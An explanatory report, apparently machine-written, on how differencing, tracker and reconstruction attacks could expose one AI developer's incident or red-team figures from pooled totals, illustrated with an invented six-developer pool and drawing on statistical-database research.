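# Differencing attacks on pooled AI safety statistics: can shared totals expose one developer's figures?

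## What are pooled AI safety statistics, and why would a developer want its share hidden?

A pooled AI safety statistic combines figures from several AI developers and is published without the separate figures. For instance, an industry body might announce that its members recorded 56 safety incidents in a quarter. The total is meant to inform readers about the industry's record while keeping each company's record private. But when the pool has only a handful of companies, someone who already knows a little about them can sometimes work out one company's figure from the total. Statisticians have studied this problem in censuses, medical databases and business surveys since at least the 1970s.

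A *contributor* is a developer whose figures go into the statistic, and its *contribution* is the figure it supplies, such as its number of incidents in a quarter or its red-team count. A *red-team count* is the number of successful attacks that testers find when they try to make a model misbehave. The *pooled total* is the sum of all contributions. The *roster* is the list of contributors behind a given total, and the publisher may or may not release this list.

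The arithmetic throughout this report uses one invented pool. Six developers, A to F, each report their number of incidents for a quarter, and the publisher releases only the sum.

| Contributor | Incidents | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 71.4% |
| B | 12 | 21.4% |
| C | 2 | 3.6% |
| D | 1 | 1.8% |
| E | 1 | 1.8% |
| F | 0 | 0% |
| Pooled total | 56 | 100% |

Real pools might be more even than this one, but lopsided ones are plausible because developers differ greatly in how many people use their models and how hard they look for problems.

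*Exact disclosure* means that someone learns a contribution precisely, such as that A had 40 incidents. *Approximate disclosure* means that someone learns it within a narrow range. Suppose a reader knows that six developers had a total of 56 incidents and that none had more than A. The largest contribution cannot be below the average, which is 56 ÷ 6, or about 9.3, so A had between 10 and 56. That range is too wide to count as a disclosure. Now suppose B has said publicly that it had 12 incidents, and C, D, E and F have each said they had fewer than five. Those four had between 0 and 16 together, so A had between 28 and 44. The reader can narrow the range this much because of *side information*, meaning anything an attacker knows from outside the pooled release.

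How narrow a range must be to count as disclosure is a choice, and width alone is a poor measure for small counts. Going from "fewer than five" to "none" narrows F's range by only four incidents, but F may want to keep private whether it had any incidents at all.

### What developers exchange now

The best-documented exchange of information between AI developers runs through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body launched in July 2023. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response* (2026) lists six members: OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Amazon. In March 2025 all the member firms signed a voluntary agreement, which the Forum described in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* as narrow and restricted to members.

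Under the agreement, members share three kinds of information. The first is vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (techniques that get around a model's restrictions) and poisoned training data. The second is threats, such as signs that a group is trying to break into a model or tamper with it. The third is what the Forum calls capabilities of concern, such as an ability to help with biological weapons or serious cyberattacks. Recipients may use this information only for safety and security work.

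By February 2026, members were using the exchange. The Forum's progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that they had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that the Forum planned to try the arrangement with developers outside its membership. Wider participation would matter for any future statistic because each newcomer changes the list of participants.

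This differs from pooling counts. Another developer needs a jailbreak's details to try it on its own model and patch the vulnerability, and a count leaves those details out. The Forum's public accounts of its work, including its standing page, *FMF Information Sharing*, mention no pooled counts, though members may exchange some privately. In slides for a May 2026 workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Forum also stated that it is "not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

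Some developers in the Forum also belong to other groups. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX as the companies that had set January dates for control standards and board reviews under a White House accord. Four of those six are also in the Forum, counting Google DeepMind as Google. If both groups published incident totals, a reader would have two sums that cover some of the same companies.

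Before pooling red-team counts, developers would have to agree on what to count. Two developers can disagree about how serious the same jailbreak is, as the Frontier Model Forum noted when it released *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. The framework, open for public comment until 21 December 2026, scores a jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how wide a range of capabilities it unlocks, how easily an attacker could use it and how easily an attacker could discover it. Incident counts have the same problem. The Forum warned that loose definitions lead companies to report inconsistently. In the invented pool, A's 40 incidents might include near-misses that B left out, and the total of 56 would then combine counts made under different definitions.

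### Pools that already exist

A limited search of public sources found no organisation that currently publishes totals of developers' own incident or red-team figures, though California law calls for an annual anonymised report on incidents. Several organisations publish combined results from external tests of multiple developers' models.

The most substantial is the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It draws on research on more than 30 systems since late 2023, but does not give the number of developers. The institute wrote that it aims to show broad trends, "not benchmark or compare specific models or developers". Many of the charts trace only the best score that any model had reached by a given date, but other parts of the report are much more detailed. For example, it compares two leading systems released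 six months apart. Testers needed 10 minutes to find an attack that reliably defeated the first system's protections against biological misuse, and over 7 hours for the second, which appears as "Model B".

A result like this is pseudonymous rather than pooled, because the reader sees one system's exact figure without its name. With a pooled total, the reader may know every contributor but not their individual figures. To identify Model B, a reader would have to match its result to a company, and the surrounding text offers a little help. Just before the comparison, UK AISI credited recent progress to extra safeguards at several companies and gave OpenAI and Anthropic as examples. This doesn't identify Model B, but it suggests which companies a reader might consider first.

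An older pool comes closer to the A-to-F case. In August 2023 visitors to the DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas spent two and a half days attacking language models in a public contest. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* listed the models' builders as Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. According to the contest's slides of initial data, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, 2,244 people took part and submitted 6,384 conversations in which they believed they had succeeded. Graders accepted 2,702 of these, about 42 per cent, a total pooled over all eight developers.

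The slides also divide all 17,469 conversations among 21 topics, from 2,350 in which people tried to extract a hidden credit card number down to 191 on overcorrection for minority groups. The 21 figures add up to the overall total, so if an organiser had blanked out one of them, readers could have recovered it by subtracting the other 20 from the total.

The contest's later transparency report, excerpted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), shows how much a pooled count can conceal. The published conversations had no vendor labels. Some vendors entered research models with little safety training, while others entered complete systems with additional layers of protection. Readers therefore cannot tell from the total alone whether the 2,702 successes were spread fairly evenly over the eight vendors or came mostly from a few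 weakly protected models.

The largest count by far comes from a contest that the security company Gray Swan ran with the British institute in March and April 2025. Gray Swan (2025) reported 1.8 million attempts, of which 62,000 (about 3.4 per cent) succeeded, across 22 models that it kept anonymous during the contest. The company did not report how many developers made those models, which matters for confidentiality. If five companies had made the 22 models, the total would combine only five developers' figures.

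In all of these cases the testers produced the figures themselves. A pool of developers' own counts would instead depend on companies handing over numbers they could otherwise keep private. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) proposes a step in that direction. METR, an evaluation group, would assess the risk of losing control of AI systems at each company, partly from information it requests from the companies, and combine the results into public assessments of the whole industry. Those results would be judgements about risk, though, which can't be subtracted from one another as counts can.

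Unlike pooled statistics, public incident trackers name developers where they can. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* shows which developers have the most reported incidents, but the developer is unknown for almost half of the incidents. The tracker classifies entries from the AI Incident Database, a collection of publicly disclosed cases that held 1,140 incidents when Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* described it in 2025. The same article mentions a site where companies can confidentially report attacks on their AI systems to MITRE, a non-profit.

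The trackers are poor side information for someone trying to break down a pooled total. Besides the missing names, they record only incidents that became public, while a developer's internal count would presumably include many that didn't. A tracker might give a lower bound on A's contribution but is unlikely to give the exact figure, and even the lower bound holds only if A and the tracker define "incident" the same way.

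### Why developers want their contributions kept private

The Frontier Model Forum observed that companies stop sharing information once they fear that doing so will lead to a regulator's penalty, weaken them against competitors or get them sued. The Forum was writing about sharing vulnerabilities and threats, but each fear also applies to sharing counts.

A regulator who saw A's 40 beside D's 1 would have an obvious reason to begin an inquiry with A. The Forum advises designers of sharing schemes to make sure that taking part does not trigger a legal duty to report, because companies would rationally respond to such a duty by sharing less.

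Developers already have reason to worry about lawsuits. The introduction to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes a growing number of wrongful-death claims against companies including OpenAI and Google, in which plaintiffs allege that chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm. If a document showed that a company had counted 40 incidents in the quarter before a death, the plaintiff's lawyer could use it to argue that the company knew of the danger. A total of 56 incidents across six unnamed companies would be much less useful in court.

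The same index illustrates the competitive reason for hiding a developer's share. The Future of Life Institute graded nine developers, from Anthropic with a C+ to Mistral with an F, and ranked them in a single table. Those grades rest on 37 indicators and a panel of experts. A bare incident count is a much worse basis for a ranking, because a developer can raise its count by having more users, defining incidents more broadly or monitoring more carefully. A's 40 could reflect any of these, but customers reading a named table would probably hold the number against A regardless. If so, the developer that looks hardest for incidents has the most to lose from publication, which gives it a reason to look less hard.

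Antitrust law is another reason for a developer to keep its share hidden. Rivals that regularly swap current, company-specific figures may find it easier to coordinate on decisions where they should compete, such as how much to spend on safeguards or how soon to release a model. The Frontier Model Forum built legal and technical arrangements for its exchange partly to comply with antitrust rules. A sum over several companies gives rivals less to coordinate on than separate figures do, and competition authorities have at times set a minimum number of contributors for such sums.

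A developer still has reason to contribute, because the total gives it something to compare its own figures with. B had 12 incidents, so when it sees a total of 56, it learns that it accounts for about a fifth of them. If B serves only a twentieth of the pool's users, its safety team has reason to investigate why its share is so high. Repeated totals are even more useful. If B's count and the pooled total both double in a quarter, the likely cause is something that affects the whole industry, such as a new style of attack, and B can look for it. Companies can also give legislators a figure for the industry without disclosing their own. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) makes a similar case for putting public incident reports into a common format, which helps people find patterns and explain trends to policymakers.

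However, B cannot tell from the total whether its 12 incidents are high or low for a company like itself. Compared with the average of 9.3, B looks slightly worse than typical, but four of the six developers had two incidents or fewer. To learn this, B would need details that the other developers are trying to withhold.

### Who might try to recover a contribution

The public starts with the least information. Journalists, investors, opposing lawyers and regulators outside the scheme see the pooled total, perhaps the list of participating developers, and whatever else they can gather. Some have plenty of time and money to gather more.

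Another contributor sees all of that and also knows its own contribution exactly. A contributor that uses its own figure to learn about the others is an *insider*. It is likely to understand the market better than a journalist does, and to have a commercial use for what it learns.

The body that adds up the figures might be an industry association, an independent evaluator or a government office. If the six developers simply send in their numbers, this body has every developer's figure (40, 12, 2, 1, 1 and 0). The developers must then trust its staff to keep the figures confidential and its computers secure, unless they use a method of addition that never reveals the separate figures to it. Such a method would not stop B from studying the published total.

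## How can totals reveal a single record?

The simplest way to recover one developer's contribution is to subtract one total from another, which is called a *differencing attack*. Suppose the publisher of the invented pool released a total of 54 incidents for A, B and C, and a separate total of 14 for B and C. The difference, 40, is A's exact number of incidents. Neither total alone would reveal A's number, since three developers could have reached 54 incidents in many ways.

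Most of the theory comes from databases about people, in which each person has a *record* containing confidential values such as a salary. In a pooled safety statistic, each developer corresponds to a person and its contribution to a salary. *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (Denning and Schlörer, 1983) gives the example of an electrical engineering department with only one female professor. Anyone who can get the total salaries of all the professors and of the male professors can work out hers by subtraction.

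The course notes *What is Aggregate?* (2021) describe a hypothetical employer that can look up how many of its employees have lupus. The count is 417 among staff who joined before 10 December and 418 among staff who joined before 11 December. If only one person started on 10 December, the employer can tell that this person has lupus. Withholding small counts would not have prevented this, because both counts are large. If the system reported a running count, the employer would see the same two numbers without anyone planning an attack.

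### Refusing queries about small and large groups

Much of the early computer science research concerned databases that calculate statistics on request. A hospital, for example, might let doctors read a patient's record but show administrators only statistics. A *query* is a request for one of these statistics, such as the number of patients with a certain diagnosis or the total cost of treating them.

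A query that covers one person reveals that person's value. An early defence was to refuse any query that covered fewer than k records, where k is a number the operator chooses. But in a database of n records, someone could still ask for the total over all n, then for the total over everyone except the target, and subtract. The operator therefore also has to refuse queries about very large groups, and answer only those that cover at least k and at most n − k records.

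Strictly, this rule also forbids the total over everyone. Denning points out in a later textbook that hiding it would achieve nothing, because anyone can calculate it by adding the totals for a permitted group and for everyone outside that group.

If outsiders could query the invented pool of six developers under this rule, with k set to 2, they could get totals over two, three or four developers. The rule would stop them from subtracting the total for B to F (16) from the overall total (56), because B to F is a group of five. They could still subtract 14 from 54, because those totals cover two and three developers.

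### Trackers

Those two permitted queries form a simple *tracker*, a set of permitted queries whose answers combine to give the answer to a forbidden one. Jan Schlörer described trackers in 1975, and Denning, Denning and Schwartz made them much more powerful in *The Tracker* (1979). Their running example is a fictional college with 12 members and a total salary bill of $194,000. Someone knows that one member, Dodd, is a female professor of computer science and wants to find out her salary. The operator refuses queries about fewer than 2 or more than 10 people.

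Schlörer's method is to split the description of the target into two parts, X and Y. In this case X is "is a woman" and Y is "is a professor of computer science". The *individual tracker*, T, is the group of people who fit X but not Y. If Dodd is the only person who fits both parts, the people who fit X are Dodd and the members of T, so:

Dodd's value = total over X − total over T

The operator will answer both queries if the group sizes satisfy this condition:

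k ≤ size of T ≤ size of X ≤ n − k

The college's five women earn a total of $90,000. The four who are not professors of computer science earn $75,000. The two groups differ by one person, which confirms that Dodd is the only female professor of computer science, so the $15,000 difference between the totals is her salary.

Schlörer originally worked with counts alone, so the asker had to guess a salary and check it. To test $25,000, the asker counts the women who belong to T or earn $25,000. There are four, the same number as in T, so Dodd doesn't earn $25,000. When the asker tries $15,000, the count rises to five, so Dodd earns $15,000. With sums of salaries, the asker doesn't need to guess. If X or T is too small for the operator to answer, the asker can add the same unrelated people to both groups, and they cancel in the subtraction.

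An individual tracker works for only one target. Denning and colleagues showed that an asker can often use a single group against everyone in the database. They defined a *general tracker* as any group T that has at least 2k and at most n − 2k members. If G is a group too small to query directly, then:

total over G = total over (G or T) + total over (G or not T) − total over everyone

Here "G or T" means everyone in G, in T, or in both. Members of G are in both combined groups, so the first two totals together include them twice. Everyone else is either in T or outside it, so those totals together include them once. Subtracting the total over everyone leaves each member of G included once.

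The size condition ensures that the operator will answer. T has between 2k and n − 2k members and G has fewer than k, so "G or T" has at least 2k members and fewer than n − k. The same holds for the people outside T, whose number also lies between 2k and n − 2k. If G is too large to query, the asker applies the formula to the people outside G and subtracts the result from the total over everyone.

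In the college, a general tracker must have between 4 and 8 members, so the seven men can serve as one. The asker adds the men's $104,000 to the women's $90,000 to get the total for everyone, and then finds Dodd's salary as follows.

| Group | People | Total salary |
|---|---|---|
| Female computer science professors or men | 8 | $119,000 |
| Female computer science professors or women | 5 | $90,000 |
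| Everyone | 12 | $194,000 |
| First row + second row − third row | 1 | $15,000 |

An operator might respond by raising k. General trackers can exist only when k is at most n/4, since otherwise 2k is larger than n − 2k. But Denning and colleagues also found a *double tracker*, which uses two groups, one inside the other, and works for k up to n/3 with at most seven queries. Schlörer later found a method that can work when k is close to n/2 and the operator answers almost no queries. Denning concluded that controls on group size alone are "doomed to failure".

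In a pool of three to seven developers, a general tracker can exist only if k is 1. The operator then already permits totals over a single developer, so the tracker adds nothing. Plain subtraction is still enough to reveal one developer's figure in many cases, as with 54 − 14.

### How common trackers are, and how hard to find

Denning and colleagues proved that a general tracker exists whenever n is at least 4k and queries can separate the records into at least 2k + 1 classes. Two records are in the same class if they share every characteristic that a query can use. With fewer classes, there may be no general tracker. Suppose k is 2 and a database has eight records, five of which are indistinguishable. A general tracker would need to select exactly four records, but any query selects either all five of the indistinguishable records or none of them, so it selects at least five records or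 at most three.

Real records tend to be easy to tell apart. Denning describes a sample of 100 records that Schlörer took from a medical database of more than 30,000. None of the 100 could be singled out with fewer than four characteristics, but about half could be with seven or fewer, and ten were enough for 98. Someone who knew ten facts about a patient could try every way of splitting those facts into two parts in at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, attempts.

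General trackers are even easier to find. Schlörer calculated that if every value of a characteristic is equally common, often more than 99 per cent of possible groups are general trackers, so an asker could find one by guessing. That condition is idealised, and in 1979 Denning and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had yet made a definitive study of real databases. Dorothy Denning and Schlörer then devised a search that starts with one group that is too small and one that is too large, and keeps adjusting them until one is the right size. On a medical database, this often took only one or two queries.

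Varied records make a database useful for research, but they also make trackers more common. In a pool of named companies, every record can be distinguished from all the others.

### A test for whether totals determine a record

Suppose the operator of the six-developer pool sets k to 3, the strictest setting that permits any queries at all. Every permitted total now covers exactly three developers. Nobody can subtract a group from a slightly larger one, because all the groups are the same size. Even so, four totals over A, B, C and D are enough to find A:

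A = (ABC + ABD + ACD − 2 × BCD) / 3

Here ABC means the total for A, B and C, and so on. The first three totals each include A, and together they include B, C and D twice each. Their sum is therefore three times A's figure plus twice BCD. Subtracting 2 × BCD and dividing by three gives A's figure. With the invented figures, this is (54 + 53 + 43 − 30) / 3, or 40.

This attack and all the trackers work by solving a set of linear equations, so a single test covers them. The *query matrix* has a row for each total and a column for each record, with a 1 where the total includes the record and a 0 where it does not. It forms the middle four columns of this table.

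| Total | A | B | C | D | Answer | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 54 | 1/3 |
| ABD | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 53 | 1/3 |
| ACD | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 43 | 1/3 |
| BCD | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 15 | −2/3 |
| Weighted sum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | |

The bottom row, with a 1 in A's column and 0 everywhere else, is A's *unit vector*. The *row space* is the set of all patterns you can make by multiplying the rows by weights and adding the results. If the totals are exact and the figures stay fixed, the totals determine A's figure whenever A's unit vector is in the row space. Applying the weights that produce the unit vector to the totals gives A's figure. The attack that subtracts 14 from 54 uses weights of 1 and −1.

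If the unit vector lies outside the row space, some other set of figures produces the same totals with a different value for A. Suppose the publisher releases the totals for ABC, ABD and ACD but withholds BCD. If the true figures for A, B, C and D are 40, 12, 2 and 1, the released totals are 54, 53 and 43. The figures 38, 13, 3 and 2 give the same totals, so a reader can't tell from them whether A had 40 incidents or 38.

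The test treats any number as a possible figure, but incident counts are whole numbers and never negative, so readers can learn more than the test indicates. With BCD withheld, they can work out that A's count is an even number between 0 and 42. A total of 0 for any group reveals that every member had 0. A reader who learns from a news story that B had 12 incidents can also add that fact to the matrix as a new row and then work out all four figures.

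A publisher can run the same test as a defence. Chin and Ozsoyoglu proposed keeping a matrix of every query already answered and refusing any new query that would let someone isolate one record. The work for each query grows with the square of the number of records, which is trivial for ten developers. But Denning and Schlörer noted that the method does not catch approximate disclosure. The publisher could still release ABC, ABD and ACD, since these totals don't determine any figure exactly. The order of requests also matters, because answering an early query can force the publisher to refuse later ones that might have been more useful.

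### Limiting how much the groups overlap

In the three-of-four attack, any two totals have two developers in common. An operator might therefore limit how many records two queries can share. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979), in *Secure Databases*, worked out how much protection this provides. Suppose that every query covers exactly s records, that any two queries share at most r of them, and that the asker already knows l of the values. To discover a new value, the asker then needs at least this many queries:

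1 + (s − l − 1) / r

The proof uses counting. The first query includes s values. One of them may be the target, and the asker may already know l of the others. The remaining s − l − 1 values must cancel out, so each must appear in at least one more query. Each further query can include at most r of them, so the asker needs at least (s − l − 1) / r further queries.

If each query covers ten records and any two may share at most two, someone with no prior knowledge needs at least six queries, since the formula gives 5.5. Someone who already knows five of the values may need only three. The formula gives a lower bound, so the number actually needed can be higher. For queries of three records that may share at most two, the formula gives two queries, but Dobkin and colleagues found that the true minimum is four, which the three-of-four attack achieves.

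Prior knowledge can also make an otherwise impossible attack succeed. Suppose the publisher of the invented pool releases totals over three developers at a time, and no two totals share more than one developer. With six developers, at most four such totals can exist together. One possible set is ABC (54), ADE (42), BDF (13) and CEF (3). No weighting of these four totals isolates any developer, but they do give the difference between A and F:

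A − F = (ABC + ADE − BDF − CEF) / 2 = (54 + 42 − 13 − 3) / 2 = 40

Anyone who knows that F had no incidents can now work out that A had 40. This is a small case of a general result by Dobkin and colleagues. Suppose each query totals s records, any two queries share at most one record, and the asker already knows one record's value. Then 2s − 2 queries are enough to reveal another value, as long as the database has at least (s − 1)² + 2 records. For groups of three, that means four queries and six records.

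With one more record, the asker needs no prior knowledge. Denning shows how five queries, each over three records, can determine one value out of seven. Two of the queries cover the other six records without overlap. Each of the remaining three covers the target and one record from each of those two groups. Adding the last three answers and subtracting the first two gives three times the target's value. In a pool of seven developers, one developer's figure could therefore be exposed even under this strict limit.

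The limit also restricts legitimate users. If the publisher has released a total over everyone, it can release almost nothing about any smaller group, since the smaller group would overlap with it completely. For this reason, Denning and Schlörer judged overlap limits to be of no practical interest. The textbook chapter *Inference Control* adds that an operator that tracks each user's queries can rarely rule out that two users are sharing their answers or that one person has registered twice.

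### Reconstruction from noisy answers

The attacks described so far rely on exact answers. *Revealing information while preserving privacy* (Dinur and Nissim, 2003) studies what an attacker can do when every answer contains some error. In its model, each of the n records holds a single secret value, 0 or 1, which might represent whether a developer had any incidents. Each query asks how many records in a chosen group are 1, and the operator returns a number that is off by at most E. The attacker knows which records each query covers.

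The attacker finds a list of 0s and 1s that fits every answer to within E. If the attacker has an answer for every possible group, any list that fits is wrong about at most 4E records. With 1,000 records and errors of up to 10, the attacker would get at most 40 records wrong, compared with about 500 from random guessing.

*What is Aggregate?* gives a short proof that a list wrong about more than 4E records can't fit the operator's answers. Such a list must contain more than 2E false 0s or more than 2E false 1s. If it has more than 2E false 0s, one query covers exactly those records. The true count for that query is more than 2E, so the operator's answer is more than E. The count according to the list is 0, which is too far from the answer, so the list doesn't fit. The same argument works for false 1s. The attacker doesn't need to know which query rules out a bad list, because the answers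 cover every group.

However, n records have 2ⁿ possible groups, too many to query in any sizeable database. Dinur and Nissim's more practical attack needs a number of queries roughly proportional to n. In the course notes' version, the attacker queries 20n randomly chosen groups and almost always ends up with at most 256E² wrong records. Each random query has at least a one in ten chance of ruling out a given bad list, meaning one with more than 256E² wrong records. After 20n queries, all the bad lists have very likely been ruled out, even if there are as many as 2ⁿ, because each has such a small chance of surviving.

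For a database of 10,000 records with errors of at most 1, this means 200,000 queries and at most 256 mistakes, or about 2.6 per cent of the records. The guarantee disappears once the errors are comparable to the square root of the number of records, which is 100 here.

Checking every possible list would still take far too long. The attacker can instead let each secret take any value between 0 and 1, find the best fit with *linear programming* (a standard, fast way to optimise under linear constraints), and round the results to 0 or 1. *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (2018) tested this in simulations. With 100 records and random noise with a standard deviation of 4, the attack recovered more than 95 per cent of the values on average after 1,150 queries, and more than 99 per cent after 2,050.

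According to Dwork and Nissim's *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases*, the result means that an operator must either keep the number of queries well below the number of records or add so much noise that the database becomes almost useless. This limit applies when the operator wants to prevent reconstruction for arbitrary queries. A small set of published statistics may be compatible with many databases, and *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) cautions that Dinur and Nissim's theory does not mean that every database has a unique reconstruction.

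The attack also can't tolerate much more noise than the theory allows. The course notes show this with an operator that draws a random fifth of the database, answers every query from that sample and multiplies the results by five. For 20n queries, the errors are only slightly larger than the square root of n. Yet the attacker learns nothing about the people outside the sample and has to guess their values, so it gets at least 40 per cent of all the records wrong. The notes don't recommend this as a privacy measure because it gives the people in the sample little protection.

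Dinur and Nissim's theorem is poor evidence about what noise would do for pools of three to ten developers. In a pool of six, if the answers may be off by 1, an attacker with all 64 possible counts could still be wrong about four developers, whereas random guessing would be wrong about three on average. The bound for random queries, 256 mistakes, is meaningless for six records. Small pools still aren't safe, because exact totals remain open to subtraction.

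### What the attacks assume

These attacks differ in their details but depend on much the same conditions:

1. The attacker has totals over several overlapping groups. In most of the examples the attacker also chooses the groups, although a running count can supply a useful pair without any choice. A single total leaves nothing to subtract.

2. The attacker knows which records each total covers. Someone who sees the totals 54 and 14 without a roster for either can still subtract them, but has no way of knowing that the result belongs to A.

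3. The figures don't change between one total and the next. Denning and colleagues state this explicitly: nobody adds, alters or deletes a record during the attack. If B revised its count from 12 to 13 after the publisher had released the total for A, B and C, the later total for B and C would be 15, and the subtraction would give 39 for A. The arrival of a new record can help an attacker, since the total before and the total after differ by the newcomer's value, but only if all the other values have stayed the same.

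4. Every total measures the same thing. If one total included near-misses and another left them out, their difference would mix A's incidents with the near-misses of B and C.

5. The answers are exact, or the errors are small compared with what the attacker wants to learn. Trackers can magnify errors as well as secrets. In the three-of-four attack, if each total could be wrong by 1, the result for A could be wrong by as much as (1 + 1 + 1 + 2) / 3, or about 1.7. That would hardly matter for A's 40 incidents, but the same error would make it impossible to tell whether D had one incident or none.

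## Do these attacks work when only fixed totals are published?

A quarterly bulletin gives an attacker much less to work with than a database that answers queries, because the attacker can't choose which totals to see. In the invented pool, nobody can ask the publisher for the total for B and C. If the publisher releases only one total each quarter, always for the same six developers, subtraction can't isolate any developer's figure. There are 5,949,147 ways to divide 56 incidents among six developers, and A's share could be anything from 0 to 56.

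Few publishers release only one total, though. They add members, correct mistakes and print breakdowns, usually because readers want them. Each new figure can differ from an earlier one by a single developer, and a reader can then subtract one from the other to isolate that developer's contribution without having to request any totals.

### Which assumptions still hold

Trackers require the asker to choose the groups, which a fixed release does not allow. Even if outsiders could query the six-developer pool, they would have no general tracker when k is 2, because it would need at least four members and at most two. A double tracker would still be possible, since k is exactly a third of n, and Denning and colleagues warned that the lack of a general tracker does not guarantee security. A fixed release can still expose A's figure if the publisher happens to print the totals 54 and 14, because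 subtracting one from the other gives A's 40.

A fixed release gives the publisher an advantage. Denning and Schlörer list choosing a safe set of statistics in advance as a separate form of protection. With six developers, the publisher can run the query-matrix test on all the planned statistics before publishing any of them. It can't do this for future releases, because it doesn't yet know who will join or which figures will need correcting.

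Totals published on a schedule, such as a count of 56, are still exact unless the publisher rounds them or adds noise.

Membership is usually easier to find out for companies than for people. Industry bodies tend to advertise their members, and companies often issue press releases when they join a safety scheme, whereas hospitals don't announce their patients.

A quarterly release most clearly breaks the assumption that values stay the same. Developer A had 40 incidents in one quarter and may have 43 in the next, so subtracting totals from different quarters mixes one developer's figure with changes in everyone else's. Two totals for the same quarter don't have this problem.

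The theorems that need many records barely apply to a pool of six, but a subtraction attack needs only two totals. A small pool can even help the attacker, who may be able to list every set of figures that fits the published numbers.

### When a developer joins or leaves

Suppose a seventh developer, G, joins the invented pool in the second quarter.

| Contributor | First quarter | Second quarter |
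|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 43 |
| B | 12 | 11 |
| C | 2 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 1 |
| F | 0 | 0 |
| *Original six* | *56* | *59* |
| G | not a member | 9 |
| Published total | 56 | 68 |

A reader who knows that G joined might subtract 56 from 68 and conclude that G had 12 incidents. The true figure is 9. The estimate is 3 too high because the other six developers' total also rose by 3, with A and C up by a combined 4 and B down by 1.

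That is still a useful estimate for an attacker. If the original six developers' total had never moved by more than four between quarters, the attacker could reasonably guess that G had between 8 and 16 incidents. The estimate works best when the newcomer's count is large compared with the usual changes in the other developers' total. An error of 3 would hardly matter if G had reported 90 incidents, but if G had reported one, the subtraction would have given 4 and the attacker would have learned little.

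The publisher can easily remove the error. A rise from 56 to 68 looks like a 21 per cent increase in incidents, but most of it comes from counting one more company. To avoid misleading readers, the publisher may add that the original six companies had 59 incidents this quarter. Both totals then cover the same quarter, and subtracting 59 from 68 gives the added company's exact figure, 9.

A percentage can expose G's figure too. If the publisher says only that incidents at the original members rose by 5 per cent, a reader can test each possible total. To the nearest whole number, a total of 58 would be a rise of 4 per cent and 60 a rise of 7 per cent. Only 59 gives 5 per cent, so G had 9 incidents.

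The publisher might instead ask G for its earlier figures and recalculate the first-quarter total to include G. If G had 8 incidents that quarter, the restated total would be 64. Anyone who kept the original bulletin could subtract its total of 56 and get G's figure of 8. Removing the old bulletin from the website would help only if nobody had saved a copy.

The same method can be used when a company leaves. If B had left after the first quarter and nobody had joined, the second-quarter total would have been 48. Subtracting this from the first-quarter total of 56 gives 8, although B's last reported figure was 12. But if B had insisted on withdrawing its past data and the publisher had restated the first-quarter total as 44, subtracting that from the original 56 would give exactly 12, the figure B was trying to protect.

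When two developers join in the same quarter, the difference gives only their combined figure. This protects each of them from outsiders as long as neither has published its own count, but either developer can subtract its own count to find the other's.

### Corrections and running totals

A late submission can expose a developer's figure in the same way as a roster change. If B misses the deadline, the publisher might release a provisional total of 44 for the other five developers and a final total of 56 a month later. Readers who know which company was late can subtract to find that it had 12 incidents.

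An ordinary correction reveals less. If B finds one more incident and the total goes from 56 to 57, readers learn the size of the correction but not B's count. Even this may be sensitive for a developer whose count is near zero. If readers know that F made the correction, they can infer from a rise of one that F had at least one incident.

Running totals add no risk when readers could work them out from figures already published, as with a year-to-date total of 124 after quarters of 56 and 68. The risk grows as updates become more frequent, because other developers' figures have less time to change between one total and the next. Suppose the pool updates a public counter every day. On the day G joins, the pool adds G's nine incidents from earlier in the quarter, and the counter jumps from 52 to 61. A pool with about 60 incidents a quarter would record none or one on most days, so a reader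 can put G's backlog at eight or nine with some confidence. Estimating G's figure from the quarterly totals gave an error of 3.

A daily counter also makes side information more useful. If a newspaper reports an incident at C on Monday and the counter rises by one on Tuesday, a reader may guess that the increase came from C. The guess could be wrong, and it covers one incident rather than C's whole contribution, but a reader could collect such guesses over a quarter.

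### Tables that divide the same incidents in different ways

Publishers often divide a total in several ways. Dobkin and colleagues give an example in which the same contributions are broken down by industry, by political party and by level of favouritism, and each breakdown adds up to 930,000. None of these totals identifies a contributor on its own, but each breakdown gives an attacker more equations to combine.

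In the invented pool, the publisher might divide the first quarter's 56 incidents by where the developers are headquartered, and then by whether they release their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for download.

| Breakdown | Group | Developers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | North America | A, B, C | 54 |
| Headquarters | Elsewhere | D, E, F | 2 |
| Weights | Released | B, C | 14 |
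| Weights | Not released | A, D, E, F | 42 |

Every group has at least two developers, and each table would look reasonable on its own. But A is the only North American developer that doesn't release its weights, so 54 − 14 gives its 40 incidents.

Requiring three developers in every group would not solve the problem. If F also released its weights, the groups in the second table would be B, C and F, with 14 incidents, and A, D and E, with 42. No weighted sum of these totals isolates A's count, so the release would pass the query-matrix test. But the first table shows that D, E and F had two incidents between them, so D and E together had at most two, and A had between 40 and 42.

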